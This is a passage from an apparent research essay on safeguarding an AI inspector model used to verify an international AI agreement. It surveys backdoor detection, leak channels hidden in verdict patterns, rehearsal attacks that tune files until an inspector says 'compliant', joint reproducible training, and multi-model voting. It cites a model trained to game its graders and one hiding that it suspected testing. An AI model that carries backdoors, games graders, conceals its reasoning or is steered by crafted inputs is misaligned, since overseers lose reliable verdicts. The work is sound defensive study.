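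A message spread over many verdicts is also easy to miss, even for a tester who has guessed the secret. Under the position code, the number 37 causes an alarm only at position 37 in a block of 100 verdicts. If a tester compares a set of files containing 37 with a set containing 82, the verdicts will differ at positions 37 and 82 and match at the other 98. Comparing one pair of files at a random position therefore has a 2% chance of exposing the leak. Testing all 100 positions would expose it, but the tester has to realise that the verdict depends on the date or file number.

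If 3,000 random pairs show no difference, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 pairs of that kind would show one. This result is weak evidence about a real inspection, because the inspecting party can supply the missing part of the trigger on purpose.

Honest mistakes also complicate the results. An inspector that raises false alarms at random on 1% of files will give different verdicts on the two files in about 20 of every 1,000 pairs. The tester can rewrite those 20 pairs in several ways and check whether the alarm still depends on the secret. If it does, the cause is probably not chance, though the model may have learned the pattern accidentally in honest training.

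### Searching for the trigger

Because testers cannot try every phrase, researchers have looked for ways to work out a trigger from the weights. The largest effort was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Several teams built detectors as self-contained software packages, which independent testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

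*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the examiner has similar models, both clean and tampered, for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that switches the model's behaviour. It needs much more computing, but it was arguably the more successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew.

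In a 2024 round on language models, every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detector from each of four teams separated tampered models from clean ones perfectly. The testers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors were too unreliable for the official round. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly no better than chance. In an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, detection performance had dropped only slightly. A supplier could therefore use a less reliable backdoor to improve its chance of passing the audit, since repeated inspections can make up for the unreliability.

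TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, and an inspector that can understand a laboratory's code would probably be far larger. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and many were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search for a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, often more precisely than their other training data. The researchers' scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and has it write 510 times under different settings. It then collects the strings that recur and tests each one in front of ordinary prompts. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable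 and very different from normal. It also has an unusual effect on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the text influences the rest, so that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that printed a fixed phrase, and none of 13 clean models. When the trigger made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models. The scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

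According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. A planted "not compliant" verdict is always the same response, which should help. But such a short verdict is highly predictable anyway, so a further increase in predictability would be hard to see. And if the trigger is technique X, there may be no short string to recover, because programmers can write the same technique in many ways.

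Tests on triggers of this kind have gone badly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor that reacted to users obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times at a single setting, and only one sample related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered it. The researchers' scoring method ranked that question second, but the samples ranked first and third were meaningless numbers.

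Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did, which a real examiner might not, and looked only for the circumstances that set it off, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* tries to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger by training it to reason backwards from its bad outputs. To use this method on an inspector, the tester would first have to know which of its verdicts were bad.

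### A puzzle with three very large models

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest on models closer in size to a real inspector. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and released all the weights along with a smaller practice model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, describes a two-person team's search for the backdoors.

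The team tried random prompts and found nothing. They also briefly tried an adaptation of Microsoft's search for recurring strings on the practice model, but it didn't help. They made progress by comparing the practice model with the public original. They subtracted one set of weights from the other, multiplied the difference and added it back, which exaggerated whatever the extra training had taught. The exaggerated model began writing out the digits of the golden ratio in words. Once the team knew the hidden behaviour, they could search for inputs that produced it, and found several short ones that included the word "pi".

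The large models were harder to audit. Exaggerating selected weights made one of them repeat "REF" endlessly, and the team eventually found long strings of nonsense that had the same effect without the exaggeration. The same search found no reliable trigger in the original DeepSeek-V3, which suggests that the tampering caused the behaviour. But zxsimon is not sure that these were the behaviours and triggers Jane Street had planted, and is least confident about the other two models.

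The team had every weight, an untampered original for comparison and the knowledge that a backdoor existed. Auditors of an inspector would know only that there might be a backdoor, and they might have no clean original. They also couldn't easily start by finding strange behaviour, as the team did, because a backdoored inspector leaks secrets by giving an ordinary verdict.

### Reading internal activity

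A model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can show that a backdoor is active even if the answer looks normal. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The examiner averages the activity in cases where the backdoor is active, averages it in cases where it is not, and subtracts:

d = mean(active) − mean(inactive).

For a new input with activity a, the probe's score is d·a, and a high score means that the input resembles the active cases.

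The TrojAI testers tried this on triggers in 40 language models. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and took the best result from any layer of each model. The average was 0.998 when training taught the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. An inspector that reads about technique X might not give its verdict until hundreds of pages later, which is closer to the second case.

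These probes learned from examples that contained the trigger, so an examiner who doesn't know the trigger could not build them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work on deliberately backdoored models in which probes scored above 0.99 even when researchers built them from general examples without the trigger. But when zxsimon tried a method of this type on the Jane Street puzzle, harmless odd strings scored about as high as real triggers.

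Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a model's activity into thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as quantities or music. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used it on models with one and eight billion parameters in which a trigger changed the language of the reply from English to French or German. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, and suppressing certain others stopped the switch, but the researchers knew the triggers in advance. Reese and colleagues had less success with a small question-answering model whose trigger word was "playfully". The features changed when the trigger appeared, but also for harmless text, so the testers could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

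### Hunting for a hidden objective

An examiner can also investigate a model's objectives without looking for a particular trigger. In an auditing game that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would score highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. Three found the hidden objective, using methods including sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team did not find it. That team could only send the model prompts and had no access to the weights or training data.

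The game's results are encouraging for audits with full access, but its model was easier to catch than a leaking inspector would be. The model's objective affected many of its ordinary answers, whereas a backdoored inspector could behave honestly in every test and change one verdict a year.

Anthropic's researchers have since built a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). They train two copies of a model together. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the words must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents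 that used the tool also investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data.

On a suspect inspector, such a tool might produce a description like "this code uses X, so report a violation", which would be strong evidence. A description that only mentioned X would be weak evidence, because an honest inspector would detect X too. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations. Both halves of the tool also start as copies of the inspected model, which is a problem if the examiner distrusts that model. It seems that no one has tested whether a supplier could plant a backdoor that also corrupts the descriptions.

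According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain how a model works to safety work that can produce results within 18 months, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. An auditor who reads only what the inspector writes will therefore miss more of what led to the verdict.

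### Full access also helps a cheat

The laboratory can use its copy of the weights to look for a leak, but also to practise getting a clean verdict. If it has broken the rule on chains of thought, it can rename variables, reword comments and rearrange files until its own copy returns "compliant", then submit that version. The inspecting party doesn't see the thousands of trial runs that came before the inspection.

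The Jane Street contest suggests how efficient this could be. The search for triggers used the weights to calculate which changes to a string would bring the model closest to a chosen output. One run on a 671-billion-parameter model tested up to 128 candidate strings at each of 300 steps and took less than an hour. Any human reader would notice that the winning strings were nonsense, but in a sealed inspection no human on the other side reads the files. Tipping a borderline verdict to "compliant" might be easier than making a model repeat "REF", because "compliant" is already one of its normal answers.

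Requiring the laboratory to commit to hashes of its existing records before it receives the weights can limit this, because the laboratory then cannot rewrite those records to suit the model. But it will have a copy of the model when it writes next year's records, so the protection lasts only until the first inspection unless the model changes.

The alternatives are to let auditors examine the model under supervision in a secure building, or to keep the model on a sealed machine that runs only agreed tests.

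| | Own copy of the weights | Supervised access | Fixed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests available | Any | Any that the visit and the building's computers allow | Only those on the agreed list |
| Testing with real secrets | Yes, in private | Risky, since the other side may be watching | Yes, if both sides trust the sealed machine |
| Practice at fooling the inspector | Unlimited | Limited by time and supervision | Limited by the number of tests |
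| What the other side learns about detection methods | Nothing | Possibly a great deal | The agreed list, and any method a side adds to it |

Fixed tools do not prevent rehearsal entirely. If the machine runs paired tests and reports only whether the two verdicts match, a laboratory can pair the files it wants to check with files it knows will pass. A match then means that the files being checked pass too. A limit of 1,000 paired tests would therefore allow 1,000 rehearsals.

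A fixed list would also exclude improvisation, which is how the Jane Street contestants made progress after standard methods failed. Anthropic's game also suggests that restrictions hinder auditors, since only the team with the least access failed, but a single team's result is weak evidence.

Who supplied the model matters more than either consideration. If one of the two states built the inspector, it has its own copy and can rehearse freely. Restricting access would then stop only its rival from rehearsing, and would make the supplier's backdoor harder to find. Access to published weights can't be restricted. Supervised access or fixed tools would make sense mainly for a third party's unpublished model, provided neither state could get a copy from the developer. In the other cases, giving both sides the full weights seems fairer, and the agreement would have to address rehearsal separately.

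### Objecting without giving away the method

A laboratory that finds signs of a backdoor may not want to reveal its method, because the supplier could train its next model to avoid the same test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe might no longer show the pattern the probe detects. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that, in an earlier result, training meant to remove backdoors made them harder to detect.

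The laboratory can keep its method private by submitting only the input that makes the model misbehave, which the other side can run without knowing where it came from. This works for a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", but if the trigger is technique X, submitting it reveals the secret the laboratory wanted to protect.

Such an input may not settle the dispute, because the supplier can say the fault is accidental. TrojAI's testers found that clean models also develop weaknesses that behave like backdoors, which they called natural trojans. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass. The supplier could also accuse the laboratory of using its copy of the weights to construct a strange input. If a clean version of the model exists, running the same search on it, as the Jane Street contestants did, would help answer that charge.

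Scores from an automatic detector can be even harder to interpret. In one test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled all five clean ones "suspicious" rather than "clean". If a "suspicious" label were enough for an objection, the parties would have rejected all eight models. The scanner's evidence against the backdoored models included attempts to run a program or download a file, and a leaking inspector would do nothing so obvious.

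Microsoft's scanner had a much better record, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. It raised no false alarms on them, yet the true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Suppose the two sides initially see a one-in-ten chance of a backdoor of the type the scanner can find. With a 21% false-alarm rate, a positive result would raise that chance to only about 32%.

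Rivals could measure a detector's accuracy without revealing how it works by adapting TrojAI's testing procedure. The laboratory would put its detector in a sealed machine with the suspect inspector and a batch of other models, some clean and some with backdoors planted by a neutral group. The machine would release only the scores. The detector would have to clear 59 clean models without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. Producing that many models of an inspector's size would be expensive. Detectors that did well on one set of TrojAI models often did worse on others.

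A simpler rule would let either side reject a model without giving a reason. This would protect both the method and the secret, and spare the supplier a public accusation. A state that wanted to avoid inspection could reject every model, so the agreement would need to limit the number of rejections and keep the last accepted inspector in use until a replacement passes. The supplier would still learn from a rejection that its rival may have found the backdoor. A state could make its rejections less informative by occasionally rejecting a model it had no complaint about, but each of these would count toward its limit.

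The laboratory's government might also prefer to keep quiet about a backdoor it found. If it understood the trigger, it could accept the inspector and plant decoy code in the files, so that the rival drew the wrong conclusion about technique X from the verdicts. The rival would have no easy way to tell, since the backdoor would appear to be working.

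## Provenance records and jointly controlled training

An audit examines finished weights for signs of tampering. The two sides could instead control how the weights are made. In a joint training run, both sides approve the inputs and either can check every step. They keep a provenance record of the data, code, random numbers and computation that produced the model. By checking the whole record, either side can rule out undeclared training examples and hand-edited weights, even if no audit could have detected them.

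### A joint run, step by step

Combining the published techniques gives a procedure with seven steps:

1. The two sides agree on the data, the code, the settings and the model they will start from, if they do not start from scratch. Either side can strike out any document. They have to catch poisoned data now, because the later steps will faithfully reproduce its effects.
2. They hash every document and every file of code, and both sign the combined hash. After that, neither can add, swap or remove an example without leaving a mismatch.
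3. They draw a random seed together, and a public formula turns it into the starting weights and the order of the data. The party running the training can no longer choose either one to suit itself.
4. They train with software that gives exactly the same result every time, and record a hash of the weights after each step. Nobody can then pass off a small change as rounding error.
5. At regular intervals they save a checkpoint, a copy of the complete state of the training, so that either side can start a recomputation partway through. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, warn that a copy of the weights alone is not enough. Changes to other stored values, such as the position in the data, can alter the result while the weights still look plausible.
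6. Each side recomputes segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, on its own machines. A mismatch exposes undeclared data, skipped steps, altered settings or direct edits to the weights.
7. Both sides hash and sign the final weights. The sealed machine checks that hash before every inspection, so nobody can substitute another model.

### Why both sides draw the seed

A seed is a number from which a computer generates all the other "random" numbers it needs. To draw one together, each side picks a number at random and sends the other a hash of it. When both hashes have arrived, both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the hashes. The seed is

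s = H(D ∘ a ∘ b),

where a and b are the two numbers, D is the signed hash of the data and code, ∘ means joining end to end, and H is the hash function. Each side fixed its number before seeing the other's, so neither can steer the result. The seed is unpredictable as long as one side chose honestly.

The idea of including D comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023). Changing a single bit of one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the data. In the paper's scheme, the trainer also contributes a 32-bit number, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. A dishonest trainer could then try some of the four billion possible seeds and keep the one it liked best, but the second party's number prevents this.

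The joint seed blocks several known tricks. A trainer who picks the starting weights can set them close to those of a model it has already prepared. A trainer who knows the current weights during training can craft an example that pushes them in a chosen direction, or get a similar effect by reordering ordinary examples. With this seed, whoever supplies the data must commit to it before knowing what the weights will be when each example is used.

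A joint seed also counters the provably undetectable backdoors that a trainer hides in the random numbers. If a public formula generates the starting numbers from that seed, the trainer cannot fit them to a secret key, and either side can regenerate them to check.

One remaining weakness is that the side that reveals its number second learns the seed first, and can walk away if it dislikes the result. Each walkout gives it one more draw, which helps very little in planting a backdoor that needs thousands of specially chosen numbers. The agreement could still limit restarts, or take the random number from a public beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. Xia and colleagues suggest using a beacon for a related purpose, choosing which steps to check.

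### Getting the same weights twice

Two computers that follow the same training recipe normally produce slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ in the last digit, and different chips add in different orders. These differences grow over thousands of training steps. The checking side therefore has to accept any weights that are close enough, and slight tampering may fall within that tolerance.

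*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results and log the direction of rounding wherever another chip might have rounded differently. The auditor copies those decisions when repeating the training. Across three types of Nvidia chip, this gave identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for the language model GPT-2, with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

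The log gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because each decision that could go either way doubles the number of models it can present as honest. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is not enough to plant a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, since all those models come from the agreed data. They leave a full analysis to future work.

A newer method removes the choice by performing every sum in a fixed order on every supported chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained this way on 400 billion tokens, or word fragments. Gensyn released the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on Nvidia or Apple chips, or on an ordinary processor, and compare the result bit for bit. Gensyn chose the seed, 42, itself, so a joint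 run would have to choose the seed differently.

The range of supported hardware is especially useful to rivals. If one side's ordinary processors produce the same hashes as the other side's Nvidia cluster, a tampered chip or compiler on either side is very unlikely to have changed the model. Chinese AI accelerators are not supported, so a Chinese laboratory would have to use other hardware or extend the software. Gensyn describes its library of operations as proprietary, so both sides would need the source code or a replacement they had written together.

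This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software. The slowdown is smaller if both sides use the same type of chip and the same software. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters under those conditions and reproduced all 2,100 steps they replayed, bit for bit. For the seven-billion-parameter model, exactness and record-keeping added 13% to 50% to the training time.

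### How much to recompute

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction p of the segments and that the checking side recomputes n segments at random. Its chance of catching at least one altered segment is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the segments are altered, recomputing 300 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered segment. That is good protection against a contractor who saves money by skipping work throughout the run. But if a supplier has altered only one segment in 10,000, the same check has just a 3% chance of finding one. If only one segment in the whole run is altered, a side has to recompute 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

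A backdoor might need only one training step. Each step in the main phase of Open-1B's training processes 1,152 passages of 4,096 tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments would easily fit into one step, although putting them all in one step might not work as well as spreading them out.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random sampling by checking more often the steps where the model's error or weights had changed by an unusual amount. They compared the two methods' audit times at the same chance of selecting a tampered step. When the tampering was an altered learning rate, their method cut the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the tampering was skipped updates, which looked normal, their method took 38% longer than random sampling. A supplier that knew the method would choose tampering that looks normal.

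Someone could also design code and data to fool a partial recomputation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting such code and data as an unsolved problem.

Two rivals should therefore probably recompute everything. For fine-tuning, this can be quick. One of Xia and colleagues' runs, 100 steps on a seven-billion-parameter model, took six minutes. A sampled audit took nearly two and a half minutes, even though it stopped early when it found a false record. Pre-training takes more compute, but replaying all of Open-1B's training would take about 116 days at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine with eight chips.

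The simplest arrangement may be for each side to run the whole training in its own country while the two sides compare hashes during training. Neither side then relies on the other's computers, and the training has to be run twice.

If the two sides compare hashes only at the end of the run and the hashes differ, they can use a procedure from Srivastava and colleagues to find the first step on which they disagree. They compare hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the midpoint of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this would take 17 comparisons. A third party could then replay that one step to see which side is right.

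### When the recipe is secret

The two sides can recompute the full training run here because neither hides any of the recipe from the other. A company selling them a finished inspector might not agree to share its recipe. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns may make developers hesitant to hand over training transcripts, the records that let someone else retrace a run.

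The problem is worse between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider having one state re-run part of another's declared AI work. This would have to happen in a data centre that both states trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A joint inspector avoids this difficulty if its training recipe contains nothing confidential. But each side will then keep its best training methods to itself, so the inspector may be weaker than one either side could build alone.

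Choi and colleagues' method also requires a full transcript, but the auditor does not have to repeat the whole run. The method relies on their finding that a model briefly memorizes the data it was just trained on, so its error on a document drops at the next checkpoint. An auditor can tell whether the trainer used the declared documents by testing 1% of them. The new checks take 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any recomputation of suspicious segments. The researchers found the memorization effect in models with up to a billion parameters.

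This test cannot detect documents that the trainer left off the list. In one experiment, the researchers secretly added computer code equal to 5% of a segment's data, or about 25 million tokens, and recomputing the segment exposed it. At the average document length in Open-1B's data, 250 poisoned documents would total only about a third of a million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

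A zero-knowledge proof would let a supplier show that it followed the recipe without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare the performance of existing systems. One system, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, one machine would need more than two years to prove as many steps as Open-1B took, even for this network, which is 160 times smaller.

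*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. This is so much faster than Kaizen that another team should reproduce the result before two states rely on it.

Liang and colleagues' own system is fast because it proves only a model's score on a chosen text. The supplier commits to a model, the auditor picks the text, and the supplier proves the score. Adding up timings for the main parts of the calculation gives 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proof doesn't cover training, so an inspector that misbehaves only after a rare trigger would pass.

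| Method | What the auditor sees | Largest model tested | Cost | Can it catch a few hundred undeclared documents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any recomputation | Probably not |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Data, code and rounding log | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.7 times the usual time for each run | Yes, if the auditor repeats the run |
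| Donaghy and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints | 1.61 billion | About 5 times the usual training time | Yes, if auditors replay every step |
| Xia and colleagues | Data, code and checkpoints | 14 billion, fine-tuning only | 13% to 50% extra training time at 7 billion, plus the audit | Only in the segments it replays |
| Kaizen | A proof | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | A proof | 13 billion | 131 seconds per evaluation | No |

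Repeating the whole training run is the strongest of these options that is practical for a joint inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs would mainly help a third-party supplier that wants to keep its methods secret, and they are not yet ready for a model as large as an inspector needs to be.

### What a perfect record leaves out

If both sides repeat every step and every hash matches, they know that the model came from the recipe, but the recipe itself may contain a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar point about bias. Their audit shows exactly which data could have caused the bias but does not remove it. Xia and colleagues say that their system cannot detect harmful data that the parties have already committed to.

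Nobody can read all the data before signing it. The collection behind Open-1B contains 332 million documents, and a person who read one a minute without stopping would need about 630 years. Each side would have to rely on its own software to search for poison, and a careful attacker would test the poison against similar software first. The attacker could also post the poisoned documents on the public web years earlier and let the other side collect them, instead of proposing them itself.

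The two sides could make poisoning harder by signing a pool of data ten times larger than they need and using the joint seed to pick a random tenth of it. An attacker that needs about 250 poisoned documents in the final selection would then have to get about 2,500 past the other side's search. If someone discovered a trigger after the inspector was in use, both sides could also use the signed record to search the data for its source.

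Data written by another AI model is a less obvious danger. Public examples of laboratory training logs with correct verdicts are scarce, so the parties would probably have a model write practice cases. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the training data contained no reference to them. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another team found it in a small Gemma model.

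A side that read every line of such data would find nothing to object to. A hidden leak with a trigger is more complicated than a fondness for cats, so it might not pass between models as easily. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the parties could reduce the risk by choosing a model to write the data that has a different base model from the inspector's. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, as its title indicates. If that is right, the parties could also reduce the risk by training all the weights, though this would cost more.

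### A base model from one side

The largest gap in the record is the model's original training. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so the two sides would be tempted to download an open-weight model and fine-tune it together. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi, come from Chinese companies, so the American side would have to trust weights from its rival's industry. If they chose an American model instead, the Chinese side would have the same problem.

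Either way, their joint record begins on the day they download the base model. It would prove that the fine-tuning was honest, but the base model could already contain a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. Donaghy and colleagues note that the developers of open-weight models such as Kimi and Qwen only partly disclose their data and methods.

The developer could not solve this problem later by handing over all its data. Unless it had trained the model with reproducible software, nobody could show that this data alone had produced the weights. Models such as OLMo and Apertus have the same problem, even though their developers publish both the data and the training recipe.

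Open-1B has a complete record but is far too weak to be an inspector. It was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. On a standard set of ten tests, Open-1B scored 50.1 and OLMo 2 1B scored 61.5. Open-1B solved 1.5% of a set of school mathematics problems.

Two governments could pay to train a better model than Open-1B. The computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on four trillion tokens, as OLMo 2 1B was, would need about 435 times as much computing as Open-1B. With Gensyn's software, that would take about two months on 10,000 of the same Nvidia chips in each country. The real figure would probably be higher, because the software loses efficiency as the cluster grows and was already down to 71% with six machines. Each later update would also need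 its own joint run, though a round of fine-tuning would take much less computing.

### Instruments that both sides can examine

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem, because the radiation from a warhead can reveal how it is built. By the 1990s, American laboratories were developing instruments that take a sensitive measurement but display only a simple result. CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, analysed a detailed gamma-ray measurement on a computer with no permanent memory. TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System), from Sandia, where Simmons had worked, compared an object's gamma rays with a stored template from a known item and reported whether they matched.

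American engineers built both, so neither is a full example of joint construction, but the designers kept the hardware and software simple enough for the other side to examine. A language model can never be that simple. Experts on both sides can read the code that trains it, which is much shorter than its list of weights, but the training data would still be hard to examine.

Rivals have also shared control of an instrument. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory with agreed sensors. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear limits. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023)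 argues that, with preparation, the secrecy problems of checking AI hardware would be no worse than those managed in nuclear arms control.

Nobody appears to have published a full plan for two rivals to train an inspector together. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested drawing the random numbers jointly. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a customer using two competing companies to audit each other's training, which is close to what two states would do. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, and think checking AI work in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues say small computing clusters that both sides can secure still need to be built. Scher and Thiergart mention a mutually trusted AI system that would evaluate other models, but say this depends on favourable advances in AI.

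American and Chinese researchers could run a first trial without an inspector. They would repeat Open-1B's training on public data with a jointly drawn seed, using about 50 chips in each country for a month, and check whether their hashes match.

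## Limiting the leak from an inspector that may be backdoored

Neither audits nor joint training can yet guarantee that an inspector has no backdoor, so a laboratory may have to let a suspect model read its files. The laboratory can still limit how much information a backdoor could leak, even if nobody finds the backdoor.

### Three systems that must agree

In Cankaya's working paper, at least three separate computer systems evaluate the evidence. The laboratory trusts one, the rival trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The systems use hardware and software from different sources and sit in a sealed area inside the laboratory's data centre, where optical splitters send each one the same input. A verdict leaves the area only if every system produces it, and both sides then receive a copy. If the systems disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

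Separate hardware does not help if every system runs the same backdoored weights, so each party would also have to bring its own model. The rival's model might then report a false violation when it finds technique X, but the laboratory's model would not, so the false verdict would never be released.

The reader who came up with technique X suggested a less strict rule. Five auditing companies from five countries would each build a model, and a gate would release the majority verdict. Three of the five would have to collude to force a false verdict.

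The table compares the rules, assuming that each model catches 90% of violations and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule | Models needed to dictate any verdict | Violations reported | Violations ending in disagreement | Violations passed as compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 90% | None | 10% |
| All of three | 3 | 72.9% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2 | 97.2% | None | 2.8% |
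| Three of five | 3 | 99.1% | None | 0.9% |

If all three models must agree, a violation almost never passes as compliant, but more than a quarter of violations produce no verdict. Whether the rival catches those violations depends on how good the investigation is.

The parties also have motives that the table ignores. A laboratory that has broken the rule can supply a model that always answers "compliant". If all three models must agree, this gives the laboratory a veto, and every violation ends in disagreement. The two sides therefore can't treat a disagreement as a harmless malfunction. If two of the three models are enough, and each rival's model always gives the answer that suits its supplier, the third party's model decides every case, so the two sides still have to find a neutral supplier.

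Five suppliers would spread that trust more widely, if five acceptable ones exist. A majority would then take three models, but a single backdoored model decides the verdict whenever the other four split evenly. If honest models raise false alarms on 1% of compliant records, an even split happens in only 0.06% of inspections. On a borderline file, where each honest model has a 30% chance of raising an alarm, it happens 26% of the time. A rival that gets a vague question into the agreement could make borderline files common.

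### Why five models are not five independent votes

If three of the five companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, a backdoor in that base model could control the majority without any of the companies knowing. Shared training data creates a similar risk. Developers collect much of the same public text, so one set of poisoned documents could reach all five models.

Even clean models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

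A simple formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels, measured a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts, were worth about 2.6 votes. With a correlation of 0.34, five inspectors would be worth 2.1 votes and three would be worth 1.8.

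Other tests had similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The table's figure of 0.9% for violations missed by three-of-five voting is therefore probably too low. If the models always failed together, voting would miss 10%, the same as one model.

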